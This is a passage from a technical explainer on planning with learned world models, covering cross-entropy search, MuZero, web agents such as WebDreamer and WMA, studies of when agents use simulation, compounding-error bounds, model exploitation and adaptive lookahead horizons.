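3. Keep the best-scoring plans, often the top tenth.
4. Replace the means and standard deviations with those of the plans just kept.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few times, then carry out the first action of the best plan.
6. Observe the result, shift the rest of the plan forward by one step, and search again from there.

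Suppose a robot has to slide a plate to the back of a shelf. In the first round, it uses its model to test pushes from 0 to 30 cm, and the best are between 9 and 15 cm. The second round draws mostly from that range, and after a few rounds nearly all the draws are close to 12 cm. With 500 plans of 12 steps in each of five rounds, the robot computes 30,000 model steps to choose one action. The method can go wrong when two plans are equally good. If the robot could pass a jug on either side, the average of the two routes would run into the jug, so step 5 uses the best plan found instead of the mean.

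Prediction errors late in a rollout do limited damage because the agent replans after every observation and will have new evidence before it reaches those steps. Replanning can't undo the action just taken, though, so a bad prediction for the first step can still lead the agent to break a plate.

### Tree search in MuZero

Random and cross-entropy search evaluate each plan separately, even when many plans begin with the same moves. A tree search reuses its predictions for those moves. Each branch is an action, each node is a predicted state, and the search extends the branches that look promising.

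MuZero, described by Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, searches in this way with three learned functions:

$$s^0 = h(o_1, \ldots, o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k).$$

The function $h$ turns the observations into an internal state, $g$ predicts the reward and the next internal state for an imagined action, and $f$ estimates the value $v$ and gives a probability $p$ to each possible next move.

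The search consists of many short simulations. Each one starts at the root, which stands for the present, and at every node follows the action with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)},$$

where $Q$ is the average result of earlier simulations through that action, $P$ is the probability from $f$, $N$ counts visits, and $c$ is close to constant. The second term favours actions that $f$ rates highly but the search has rarely tried. Suppose one move has $Q = 0.5$, $P = 0.6$ and 30 visits, and another has $Q = 0.4$, $P = 0.3$ and 3 visits. With $c = 1.25$ the scores are 0.64 and 0.94, so the next simulation tries the second move even though its average is lower.

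When a simulation reaches an action that the search has not tried from that node, MuZero applies $g$ and $f$ once and adds the new state to the tree. It then uses the predicted rewards and value to update every $Q$ and $N$ along the path. After the last simulation, it picks a real move according to the visit counts at the root, observes the result, and builds a new tree.

MuZero used 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games. Without knowing the rules, it matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that had them, in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. It also beat the previous best Atari system, R2D2, which had no model of its surroundings, in 42 of 57 Atari games.

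Extra search helped much more in Go than in Atari. In Go, MuZero matched a search that used the true rules, even at 10 seconds per move, after training with about 0.1 seconds. In Atari, the gains were small and stopped at around 100 simulations, which Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest was because the model was less accurate there. MuZero also played Atari well with a single simulation, which amounts to taking the policy's move without searching, because the policy had trained on the results of earlier searches and already had much of their benefit.

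These results come from games with a clear score, which the program could play for billions of frames. A household robot or a web agent has neither a clear score nor the chance to practice that much.

### Propose, simulate and score

Earlier web agents also used tree search, but on real pages. The agent would follow a link, judge the result, and go back if it looked poor. In a test environment, going back means resetting the site and repeating the earlier clicks. On a live shopping site, the agent can't reset the database and may be unable to cancel an order.

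WebDreamer, described in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), replaces the real visits with forecasts written by a language model. At each step, a language model proposes several actions and then removes those that look irrelevant. For each remaining action, a language model writes a short description of how the page would change. If the horizon is longer than one step, it also proposes the next action and describes the predicted result. A scoring prompt then marks each predicted outcome as complete (1.0), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the program averages the marks over several simulations. The agent carries out the action with the highest average.

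With GPT-4o in every role, WebDreamer did better than a reactive agent, which picks an action without forecasting its result:

| Test | Tasks | Reactive | WebDreamer | Tree search on real pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena (copies of three sites) | 233 | 17.6% | 23.6% | 26.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web (live sites) | 100 | 26.0% | 37.0% | not possible |
| Mind2Web-Live (live sites) | 104 | 20.2% | 25.0% | not possible |

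These results come from a time when web agents failed at most tasks, and the samples are small. The gain on Mind2Web-Live is five tasks. Gu and colleagues also trained their own world model, Dreamer-7B, on 3.1 million automatically collected interactions. It is small enough to run cheaply and came within two percentage points of GPT-4o on all three tests.

WebDreamer did best when it looked one step ahead, and its advantage shrank at two and three steps. The language model tended to propose convenient next actions that the predicted page did not offer, so every candidate action seemed to lead to success and the scores no longer distinguished between them. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) describes a later method, ITP, that learns how many steps to look ahead.

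Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Web Agents with World Models*, built a similar agent called WMA around a trained world model. They first checked whether language models of the time could predict what a click would do. Given the correct next page and a similar wrong one, four models picked the correct one only 55% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. But the same models chose actions better when they were shown the true results. GPT-4o, for example, picked the right action out of ten 53% of the time without the results and 73% of the time with them.

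WMA's world model is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 14,000 steps from WebArena, a set of simulated websites. A program first matches the elements of the old and new pages and lists what appeared, disappeared or changed. A language model turns this list into a short description $\tilde o_{t+1}$, which becomes the training target. When the agent runs, it samples $k$ actions and chooses

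$$\hat a_t = \arg\max_{a_t^i} V(I, o_t, a_t^i, \tilde o_{t+1}^i),$$

where $I$ is the user's instruction and $V$ is a second language model that estimates progress.

On the 812 WebArena tasks, the success rate rose from 12.8% to 16.6% with GPT-4o choosing the candidate actions, and from 9.4% to 13.5% with GPT-4o-mini. In a smaller test on 200 tasks, forecasts helped only when they came from a model trained on short descriptions of changes. The full system, which used such a model, solved 22% of the tasks, compared with 18% for the same system without forecasts. It solved 17.5% with forecasts from GPT-4o-mini, which had seen two examples but had no training on websites, and 14.5% with forecasts from a model trained to predict whole pages.

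Comparing several actions also worked better than revising one. On map tasks, an agent solved 11.6% with no forecast and 13.4% when it could revise its chosen action after seeing the forecast for it. The full loop, which compared several candidate actions, solved 22.3%.

The forecasts were often poor. Chae and colleagues sorted 50 faulty ones by hand. In 42%, the model had invented something, such as a product the shop did not sell, and another 24% were correct but too vague to be useful.

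### Why the most likely forecast can mislead

A language agent often works from a single forecast per action, usually the most likely one. Suppose a robot can carry a whole stack of plates in one trip (action A) or make two trips (action B). Action A is worth +10 if the stack arrives, which happens with probability 0.95, and −100 if it falls. Action B is worth a certain 6. The most likely forecast for A shows the plates arriving safely, so A seems to be worth 10 and the robot chooses it. The full distribution gives

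$$0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times (-100) = 4.5,$$

which is less than 6, so the robot should make two trips.

Drawing a few random forecasts isn't a reliable fix. Twenty independent samples include no falls 36% of the time. With 100 samples, the average for A drops below 6 only if at least four show a fall, and about a quarter of the time fewer do. With 1,000 samples, the error rate is about 2%. A model that outputs the probability of a fall directly avoids this sampling problem, but that probability must be accurate. The two actions are equally good when the chance of a fall is 3.6%, so the robot will choose the wrong action if the model's estimate is 3% instead of 5%. Training data with few failures can easily cause an error of that size.

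The scoring scale can also hide the risk. On WebDreamer's scale, a stack that arrives is "complete" and a broken one is "incorrect", so A averages 0.95. The first of two trips is "on track" and gets 0.5. The lowest score is 0, so a smashed stack scores no lower than a wasted click. An agent that can do lasting damage needs a scale that extends well below 0, or a separate check that blocks such actions.

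MuZero has a different limitation, which is that its function $g$ always gives a single next state for each action. The predicted reward can still settle on the average, 4.5, so MuZero could get this particular choice right. But with only one predicted state, the search can't branch into "plates on the shelf" and "plates on the floor" and plan a different next move for each. Schrittwieser and colleagues left random transitions for future work.

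### When the agent decides whether to simulate

In WebDreamer and WMA, program code requests a forecast for every candidate action. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues released *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* in January 2026 and presented it in July at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. The paper examines agents that must decide for themselves whether to request a forecast. It covers nine vision-language models, which take in images as well as text: four GPT models, two Llama 4 models and three Qwen2.5-VL models.

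Each model worked in three modes. In the hidden mode, it had no information about the world model. In the optional mode, it could either act or send its actions to the world model to see the predicted result. In the compulsory mode, its instructions were to simulate before acting.

There were four agent tasks: crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, finding an object in a 3D room, moving objects with a robot arm, and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. For these, the world model was an exact copy of the environment. The agent saw what would really happen, so inaccurate forecasts can't explain any failure. The average success rates were:

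| Model | Hidden | Optional | Compulsory | Episodes with a call (optional mode) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 4% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 30% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 16% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 38% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35% | 27% | 23% | 99.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42% | 38% | 27% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 24% | 53% |
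| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 24% | 22% |

With optional access, six models did worse on average, one stayed the same, and the two GPT-5 models gained one or two points. Qian and colleagues report a loss of up to 5% in their abstract, but the average scores fell by as much as 8 points with optional access and 25 with compulsory use. Some results on individual tasks were better, with GPT-5 rising from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban.

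The other half of the study used four sets of questions about images: 3DSRBench, MMSI-Bench, SAT and Spatial-MM. The world model was Wan2.1, a video generator that produced the views the agent asked for. No model's average accuracy changed by more than a point when it had the option of using the generator. Five of the nine models called it on fewer than 1% of questions, and GPT-5 never did.

Qian and colleagues report that agents misused about 15% of the forecasts. To find out how, they examined 60 cases by hand and drew up categories of success and failure. GPT-4o then labelled the rest, and it had agreed with the human label for the main cause in 82% of the 60. Their diagnosis is that agents have trouble at three points:

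- **Deciding when and what to simulate.** Agents skip useful simulations, run unnecessary ones, or write vague requests.
- **Reading the result.** An unclear request produces an ambiguous picture, which the agent then misreads. This was the main problem with the image questions.
- **Acting on it.** In the agent tasks, models often replanned again and again without making progress.

Agents also tended to simulate only the action they already favoured. If the initial guess is wrong, a plausible simulation of it can make the agent more confident in the mistake. Qian and colleagues recommend simulating several guesses and comparing them, which model-predictive control does automatically.

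Episodes with more calls had lower success rates. This doesn't prove that the calls did harm, because a difficult episode would produce both more calls and more failures.

The design of the experiment probably accounts for part of the decline. An episode ended after 15 turns, and every simulation used up a turn. In the compulsory mode, GPT-4o-mini averaged 14.4 turns, of which 12.3 were simulations. That left about two turns for real actions, compared with about nine in the hidden mode, so its fall from 27% to 4% is unsurprising. The instructions also described the simulator as "predictive, not authoritative", although it was exact in the agent tasks, which gave models a reason to discount correct results. Each case ran only once, no model had been trained to use the simulator, and the study left out Claude and Gemini because of cost. The newest model tested, GPT-5, dates from 2025.

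Even so, the results for GPT-4o suggest that how a model gets forecasts affects how well it uses them. When Chae and colleagues gave GPT-4o the true result of every candidate action, it chose much better. In the study by Qian and colleagues, it had to request true results, and it did slightly worse than without them. The tasks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text world models, argues that the reach of lookahead depends on how accurately the model approximates the real environment, but perfect accuracy was not enough in the four agent tasks.

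### Tests on newer models

Chen and Chen (November 2026) returned to the fixed loop with newer open models in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*. They used ALFWorld, a text environment of household tasks, and a planner like WebDreamer's, in which one language model writes the forecasts and scores the actions. They varied only the note attached to each candidate action. An exact planning program supplied the correct answer for 1,590 decisions, each with four candidates, one of which was impossible to carry out.

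| Note attached to each action | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| The model's own forecast | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| Own forecasts, shuffled between actions | 62.5% | 78.2% | 77.0% |
| The true next observation | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |

Shuffled forecasts made the models' choices worse and true ones improved them, so the forecasts did influence the choices. The models' own forecasts made almost no difference. Correctly predicting that an action would fail mattered most, and Llama described 86% of the impossible actions as successful. Qwen and Gemma made this mistake about a quarter of the time, but the failures they predicted were mostly ones they would have avoided without a forecast. Forecasts from a better-informed model did help, and Llama gained 5 points when it read Qwen's.

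The results were different over whole tasks. Qwen solved 81.3% of 134 unfamiliar games when it scored actions without notes and 90.3% when it used its own forecasts, about the same as with true observations (88.8%). Yet when Qwen followed a forecast of where a needed object was, the object was there only 32% of the time. A note that made no prediction and only repeated what the agent had last seen at each place raised success to 87.3%. Chen and Chen conclude that writing a forecast mainly reminds the agent of things it already knows at the moment it needs them.

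Some of WebDreamer's gain may have come from the text about each action and not from predicting the page. Gu and colleagues found that their planner did much worse without forecasts, but removing the forecasts also removed that text. Gemma had no net gain from scoring actions with forecasts. Scoring alone lowered its success from 77.6% to 70.9%, and adding forecasts brought it back to 76.9%. The whole-task results come from two mid-sized models, a single run and one predictable environment.

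Larger models show bigger gains in a different setting. In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) asked models to write complete plans for 100 cooking tasks and checked the plans with a hand-built kitchen simulator. The simulator caught impossible actions, such as picking up an egg with a full hand, and hidden mistakes, such as cutting salad on a board that had held raw chicken. When models were instructed to predict each action's effects, check them for problems and revise the action if necessary, the number of plans with any failure fell from 87 to 46 for GPT-5.4 and from 89 to 48 for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3 Flash improved only from 83 to 76, and two smaller open models hardly changed on this measure.

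GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 also used more reasoning effort in the runs with predictions than in the ordinary runs, so some of the gain may come from longer thinking. But a separate test with GPT-5.4 shows that predicting states and checking for hazards reduce different kinds of errors. Keeping track of predicted states cut impossible actions from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan but left hidden mistakes unchanged at about 1.1. Asking the model to look for hazards halved the hidden mistakes. For example, a model can correctly predict that the cutting board will have chicken juice on it and still put the lettuce there, unless something makes it check whether that is a problem.

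Agents that call software tools also provide some positive evidence. The agent in *MCP-Cosmos* (2026) drafts a series of tool calls, simulates their results, and revises the draft before running anything. Chu and colleagues report that this made the calls more successful and their inputs more accurate on more than twenty tasks. No one appears to have repeated the three-mode experiment on the newest models, so it is still unclear whether those models have learned when to simulate.

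### What lookahead costs and when it is worth it

For a plain search, the number of model steps per decision is the number of candidates times the rollouts for each, times the horizon, times the number of search rounds. A full tree grows much faster. With five actions at every step, looking three steps ahead takes 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 model steps. MuZero limits the number of model steps by fixing the number of simulations in advance, and each simulation adds one state to the tree.

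Language models are slow enough that even a few forecasts matter. Gu and colleagues measured the average time per task on VisualWebArena:

| Site | Reactive | WebDreamer | Tree search on real pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifieds | 68 s | 184 s | 749 s |
| Reddit | 84 s | 234 s | 972 s |
| Shopping | 88 s | 179 s | 786 s |

WebDreamer took two to three times as long as the reactive agent, and tree search took 9 to 12 times as long. Chae and colleagues report a similar gap, with WMA taking 140 seconds and tree search taking 748. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) rules out tree search for agents that call paid tools, because the inputs to a call can be any text and each forecast takes too long. Its method simulates a single course of action, which is enough to estimate the cost of the remaining calls but doesn't compare alternatives.

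Lookahead is worth its cost $c$ when

$$p \times g > c,$$

where $p$ is the probability that it changes the agent's choice and $g$ is the average improvement when it does. Suppose the delay costs 1 point per step and lookahead corrects 5% of choices. If a wrong click only means reloading a page, a loss of 4 points, the average benefit is 0.2 and the agent should simply click. If a wrong click places an order that can't be refunded, a loss of 100 points, the benefit is 5. But $g$ can also be zero or negative. If half of the changed choices are improvements and half are equally large mistakes, the agent has paid for nothing.

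Lookahead therefore suits actions that are hard to reverse, provided that the model can predict how the candidates' results will differ. It adds little when the policy already chooses well without it, as MuZero's did in most Atari games. It may also be too slow for a fast-moving robot. The video-generating model that took 4 minutes per action on a robot arm could not be used to catch a falling cup.

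An agent can also reserve full search for the steps that need it. Pan built a robot planner, ForesightIL, that takes candidate actions from a fixed policy, rolls them forward in a world model, and ranks them by the estimated number of steps left to the goal. A small predictor estimates the world model's error from its internal activity, and the planner runs a full search only at steps that the predictor marks as untrustworthy. In simulation and on two real robot tasks, ForesightIL did substantially better than the policy alone. It matched the results of planning at every step with about half as much planning and up to half the computation.

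## How far ahead a forecast can be trusted

Any planner needs a limit on how many predicted steps it relies on. A very short horizon misses delayed benefits, such as those of washing a plate. But each additional step is another prediction the model can get wrong, which gives the planner more chances to choose a plan that looks good only because of an error.

### Compounding error

To work out how much damage errors can do as they pass from step to step in a rollout, we need a measure of how wrong each step is. The usual one is total variation distance. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the next state, it is

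$$D_{TV}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_s |P(s) - Q(s)|,$$

the share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place. If a wet plate really slips 5% of the time and the model predicts 4%, the distance is 0.01.

Suppose the distance is at most $e$ for every state and action. The rollout and reality start from the same state. After one step, the model has misplaced at most $e$ of the probability. The second step inherits that error and adds at most $e$ more, so after $t$ steps the misplaced share is at most $te$, as Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) prove in *When to Trust Your Model*. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, this can change the expected reward at step $t$ by at most $te$. Adding up $H$ steps gives

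$$|J - \hat J| \le \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} te = \frac{eH(H-1)}{2},$$

where $J$ is the true expected return of a plan and $\hat J$ is the predicted one. With $e = 0.01$, a 10-step forecast is off by at most 0.45 out of a possible 10. A 100-step forecast can be off by 49.5 out of 100, so a horizon ten times as long allows an error 110 times as large. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this quadratic growth as the reason why some methods use rollouts of fewer than about 10 steps.

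The bound is one form of a result called the simulation lemma. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that it is too loose at long horizons, because it lets the model misplace another 1% at every step even if that probability was already in the wrong place. They track the share that is still right, which is at least $(1-e)^t$ after $t$ steps, and obtain

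$$|J - \hat J| \le H - \frac{1-(1-e)^H}{e}.$$

This gives 0.44 out of 10 and 36.6 out of 100.

No general bound can be lower, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it. A household version of their case is a plate that stands safely on a shelf and earns 1 point per step, while the model predicts a 1% chance at each step that it falls and earns nothing from then on. Over 100 steps the plate earns 100 points, but the model predicts 63.4. The error can also run the other way, with the model predicting 100 points for a plate that does risk falling and earns 63.4 on average. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements have to come from how developers train the model, since better analysis can't remove the dependence on the horizon.

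### When real forecasts do better or worse

In the worst case, every model error affects the return, all the errors push it in the same direction, and none is ever corrected. Real errors are often harmless. *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (2024) uses a version of the lemma that counts an error only if it changes the predicted value of the next state, and only in states that the policy visits. Predicting the wrong colour for a towel doesn't count if the colour has no effect on that value. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel.

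Some surroundings correct small errors, and others magnify them. Suppose each step multiplies the existing error in a plate's position by $L$ and adds a new error of 1 mm. After $k$ steps the error is

$$\frac{L^k - 1}{L - 1} \text{ mm}.$$

A rack with slots guides the plate into place, so $L$ might be 0.8, and the error never exceeds 5 mm. For a plate balanced on its edge, $L$ might be 1.2, and the error reaches 19 cm after 20 steps. With the same one-step accuracy, a forecast can therefore be trusted much further ahead for the plate in the rack than for the balanced plate.

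The bound can also be too optimistic, because it requires $e$ to hold in every state that the plan reaches. Developers measure the error on recorded data, and a new plan may lead to states the data do not cover. Janner and colleagues derived a cautious bound that allows for this. According to that bound, the best rollout length was zero, which means not using the model at all. They then measured how fast the model's error grew as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data. The error grew more slowly for models with more training data, slowly enough to justify short rollouts.

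### Model exploitation

A second problem is that when a planner compares many forecasts and keeps the best one, that forecast tends to be too optimistic, even if the forecasts are right on average. Suppose 100 plans have equal true value, and the model's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The planner will choose the plan with the largest overestimate, which is about 2.5 on average. With 1,000 plans, it is about 3.2. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

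The expected largest error among $n$ plans has no simple exact formula. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give the approximation

$$m_n \approx (0.2069 \ln \ln n + 0.942)^4,$$

which is 2.50 for 100 plans, 3.24 for 1,000 and 4.87 for a million.

If the plans are equally good, the agent gets less than it predicted but loses nothing by its choice. If their true values differ, the search is still useful, but the chosen plan is worth less on average than its score. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the average overestimate as $\sigma m_n\sqrt{1-q}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors and $q$ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences. If the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, $q$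 is one half. The best-looking of 100 plans then seems 3.5 points better than average but is only 1.8 points better. An error that raises every plan's score equally does no harm here because it doesn't change which plan is chosen.

Assuming normally distributed errors may understate the danger, because a learned model can be accurate almost everywhere and badly wrong in a few places. Suppose one plan in 1,000 gains 10 undeserved points because the model wrongly predicts that a plate can pass through a closed cupboard door. A search of 100 random plans includes such a plan about 10% of the time, and a search of 1,000 includes one 63% of the time. The cross-entropy method makes this worse, because after finding one such plan it draws more plans like it. Researchers call this model exploitation. Longer horizons make it more likely, since they increase both the size of the errors and the number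 of possible plans. A plan that deceives the sensors is a different danger, because even an accurate model can give it a high score.

### Remedies and what they give up

The best-known remedies date from 2018 to 2020. The benchmark scores from those years are outdated, but newer planners still use the same mechanisms.

MBPO, the method of Janner and colleagues, keeps rollouts short and starts each from a state the agent has already visited. After each real step, it draws 400 states from its record of all those visited, runs a rollout of $k$ steps from each using an ensemble of seven networks, and trains the policy on the results. A task can therefore last 1,000 steps even though the rollouts in the main tests never exceeded 25. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO needed 300,000 real steps to match what SAC, a leading method without a world model, achieved in 3 million.

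On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened rollouts from one step to 15, but one-step rollouts alone kept much of the benefit. The model was still reasonably accurate over 200 steps, yet the policy learned less well from rollouts of that length, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to be useful. With short rollouts, the policy's predicted returns closely followed its real returns, which suggests that the policy was not exploiting the model. The model also tended to underestimate the real return on the other tasks.

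Short rollouts don't directly show later consequences. They also need to start from stored states that cover the task, whereas an agent that plans while it works can start only from its current real state. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) builds on MBPO by estimating where the model is reliable and adapting the rollouts to that estimate.

An agent can predict fewer steps and use a learned value estimate for the rest. TD-MPC, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe, combines a learned value estimate with model-predictive control. Suppose a task has 100 steps left, $e$ is 0.01, and the agent predicts 10 steps before it applies the value estimate. The first 10 rewards are off by at most 0.45 in total. After those 10 steps, the model has misplaced at most 10% of the probability, and the other 90 steps are worth at most 90 points, so this adds an error of up to 9. If the value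 estimate is itself off by at most $v$, the total error is at most $9.45 + v$, compared with 49.5 for the full rollout. The shorter rollout therefore has a smaller worst-case error unless $v$ exceeds about 40.

The drawback is that a single number replaces most of the forecast. A critic trained on past experience may also assign a high value to a state that leads to a hazard absent from that experience. The planner can exploit the critic's errors just as it exploits the model's.

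Ensembles reveal some of the uncertainty in a learned model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) describes PETS, which uses an ensemble of five networks. For each candidate plan, PETS simulates many copies of the current state, called particles. Each particle either follows one network for the whole rollout or switches to a random network at each step. PETS scores the plan by the particles' average reward. On a simulated running robot, it needed one-eighth as much data as SAC.

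PETS does not penalise disagreement as such. If two plans have the same average reward, they get the same score, even if the networks agree about one and contradict each other about the other. MOPO, a 2020 method that Wang, Cheng and colleagues class as conservative, learns from a fixed set of recordings and lowers the predicted reward where the model is uncertain:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \kappa\, u(s,a).$$

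Here $u$ estimates the uncertainty and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $u$ measures disagreement and $\kappa$ is 1, a plan with a predicted return of 8 and a total disagreement of 3 scores 5. It ranks below a plan with a predicted return of 7 and a disagreement of 0.5, which scores 6.5.

This makes the agent avoid unfamiliar plans, including good ones, and someone has to choose $\kappa$. It also can't reveal mistakes that the networks share. Arbuzov's formula for a panel of judges applies equally to networks. If $B$ networks have errors of variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, the error of their average has variance

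$$\sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{B}\right].$$

With five independent networks, the best-looking of the 100 equal plans would be overestimated by 1.1 instead of 2.5. If the networks' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the overestimate is 1.9, and adding networks can't bring it below about 1.8.

Replanning after every step keeps errors from compounding over the whole task, but it requires a full search each time, and the model's errors can mislead each new search. If the model predicts that a plate will pass through a cupboard door, the robot may push the plate against the door, observe that the plate hasn't moved, and choose the same plan again.

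The agent can also predict at a coarser time scale, so that one step covers a whole skill, such as washing a plate. Suppose a 100-step task consists of 10 skills of 10 steps each, and the model predicts the reward within each skill correctly from its starting state. If the predicted distribution after each skill is off by at most $e'$, the simple bound becomes

$$10 \times e' \times \frac{10 \times 9}{2} = 450e'.$$

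This is lower than the 49.5 for single steps as long as $e'$ is below 0.11, so the coarse model can be about 11 times less accurate per prediction and still do as well. Lobel and Parr extend their analysis to such multi-step actions, called options. However, the agent loses the detail within a skill. A forecast that jumps from a dirty plate to a clean one does not show the plate knocking against the tap, and it gives the agent no chance to change course halfway.

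### Letting the agent choose the horizon

A fixed horizon gives every decision the same amount of lookahead, but picking up a sponge may need none and choosing where to search for it may need several steps. *Imagine-then-Plan* (ITP; Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a method for text agents, lets the agent choose a horizon $K_t$ at each step. The horizon ranges from 0 to a maximum of 5 in ALFWorld, 8 in ScienceWorld, 7 in WebShop and 3 in StableToolBench. The agent's policy proposes an action and a world model predicts the result, and this repeats for $K_t$ steps. The agent reads this imagined future before choosing its real action. If $K_t$ is 0, it acts straight away. Unlike the planners in the previous section, ITP imagines one future at each step instead of comparing several.

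The version without extra agent training uses two prompts. One has the language model output a single whole number, and the other has it look for progress and problems in the imagined future before it acts. The trained version adds a small output layer that assigns a probability to each horizon, and it is trained in three stages.

The first creates examples of good horizons, which recordings of experts do not contain. For each expert action $a_t^*$, the world model predicts the results of the expert's next $k$ actions, giving a forecast $\hat\tau_t^{(k)}$. The label is the horizon that makes the expert's choice most likely, after a charge for each imagined step:

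$$\tilde K_t = \arg\max_{0 \le k \le K_{\max}} \left[\log p(a_t^* \mid s_t, \hat\tau_t^{(k)}) - \lambda_K k\right].$$

Suppose the initial policy gives the expert's action a probability of 0.30 with no forecast, and 0.45, 0.70 and 0.75 with one, two and three steps. If $\lambda_K$ is 0.2, the scores are −1.20, −1.00, −0.76 and −0.89, so the label is 2. This procedure may be flawed because the forecast follows the expert's own actions, so it may reveal the action the policy is about to be scored on. That would make lookahead seem more helpful than it is.

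In the second stage, the agent learns to imitate the expert's actions given these forecasts and to predict the horizon labels. The third is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the choice of horizon and the choice of action together. The reward at each step is

$$r_{\text{env}} - \lambda_K K_t - \lambda_{\text{step}},$$

with $\lambda_K = 0.2$ and $\lambda_{\text{step}} = 0.01$, so the agent has to find lookahead worth its cost.

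With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the success rates were:

| Test | Reactive agent, no training | ITP, no agent training | Best trained rival | ITP, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (140 tasks) | 19.3% | 41.4% | 82.1% | 88.6% |
| ScienceWorld, unseen (151 tasks) | 8.6% | 19.9% | 54.3% | 57.0% |
| WebShop (210 tasks) | 18.6% | 25.3% | 61.2% | 68.1% |
| StableToolBench (169 tasks) | 26% | 35% | 44% | 68% |

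The trained version also scored highest in ALFWorld with two other language models, although with Llama-3.1-8B its lead was about one point. On the unseen ScienceWorld tasks, a tree-search method called RAP reached 27.1% without training, well above the untrained version of ITP.

Fixed horizons worked best at a moderate length. In ALFWorld, success peaked at three steps and then fell, and a smaller share of the predicted facts were correct as the horizon grew. Liu and colleagues report that adaptive horizons succeeded more often than any fixed horizon they tried, with much less computation. The trained agent's lookahead added only 21% as many tokens as always looking five steps ahead. Adaptive horizons also beat random ones, so the gain did not come just from varying the length. Agents chose longer horizons in environments with longer tasks.

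Other comparisons make it less clear how much of the overall gain comes from foresight. An untrained agent with no world model, which spent similar computation choosing among several candidate actions, solved 36.4% of the ALFWorld tasks. It beat the reactive agent by 17 points, compared with 22 for untrained ITP. Without reinforcement learning, the trained version fell from 88.6% to 71.4%, almost the same as the 70.7% of an agent that only imitated experts. Reinforcement learning therefore produced most of the gain, but it also improved the choice of actions, and the comparisons do not include the same training with lookahead switched off.

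Lookahead also slowed the agent. The median decision took 14.2 seconds, and the median time spent on imagination was 7.8 seconds. *ParallelWorld* (2026), a later method for agents in physical environments, explores several imagined futures and decides after each imagined step whether another step is necessary, instead of fixing the horizon in advance.

### Choosing a horizon from held-out runs

A developer can choose a horizon by measuring how a particular model's errors grow. The developer feeds the model the recorded actions from many starting points in runs held out of training, then plots the prediction error at each horizon. Janner and colleagues did something similar with a 450-step run of the Hopper robot. They replayed its actions in the model 1,000 times, and the regular hopping motion gradually disappeared as the predictions spread out.

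A plot of forecast error against the number of steps ahead needs a line marking the largest error that would leave the decision unchanged. A high percentile of the error is more informative than the average. For text, the developer can plot the share of important facts that the model gets wrong. It also helps to plot the error of a forecast that assumes nothing changes. Once the model does no better than that forecast, longer rollouts add little.

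Recorded actions reveal compounding error but not exploitation, because no planner selected them for their predicted results. The developer should therefore also let the planner choose some plans, carry them out in full without replanning in a safe test setting, and compare the outcomes with the forecasts. Suppose a robot can tolerate an error of 3 cm when it places a plate. With invented numbers, the results might be:

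| Horizon | Median error, recorded actions | 95th percentile, recorded actions | 95th percentile, planner's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 cm | 0.8 cm | 1.0 cm |
| 2 | 0.5 cm | 1.3 cm | 1.8 cm |
| 4 | 0.9 cm | 2.6 cm | 4.2 cm |
| 8 | 1.9 cm | 5.5 cm | 9.0 cm |

The median would allow a horizon of 8 and the 95th percentile for recorded actions a horizon of 4, but the planner's own choices allow only 2. For the plans the planner chooses, the average gap between predicted and real returns also directly measures how much it overestimates their returns. If the model predicts free movement well but contact badly, each needs its own plot and perhaps its own horizon. Forecasts of harm also need a separate plot, since they can lose accuracy at a different rate.

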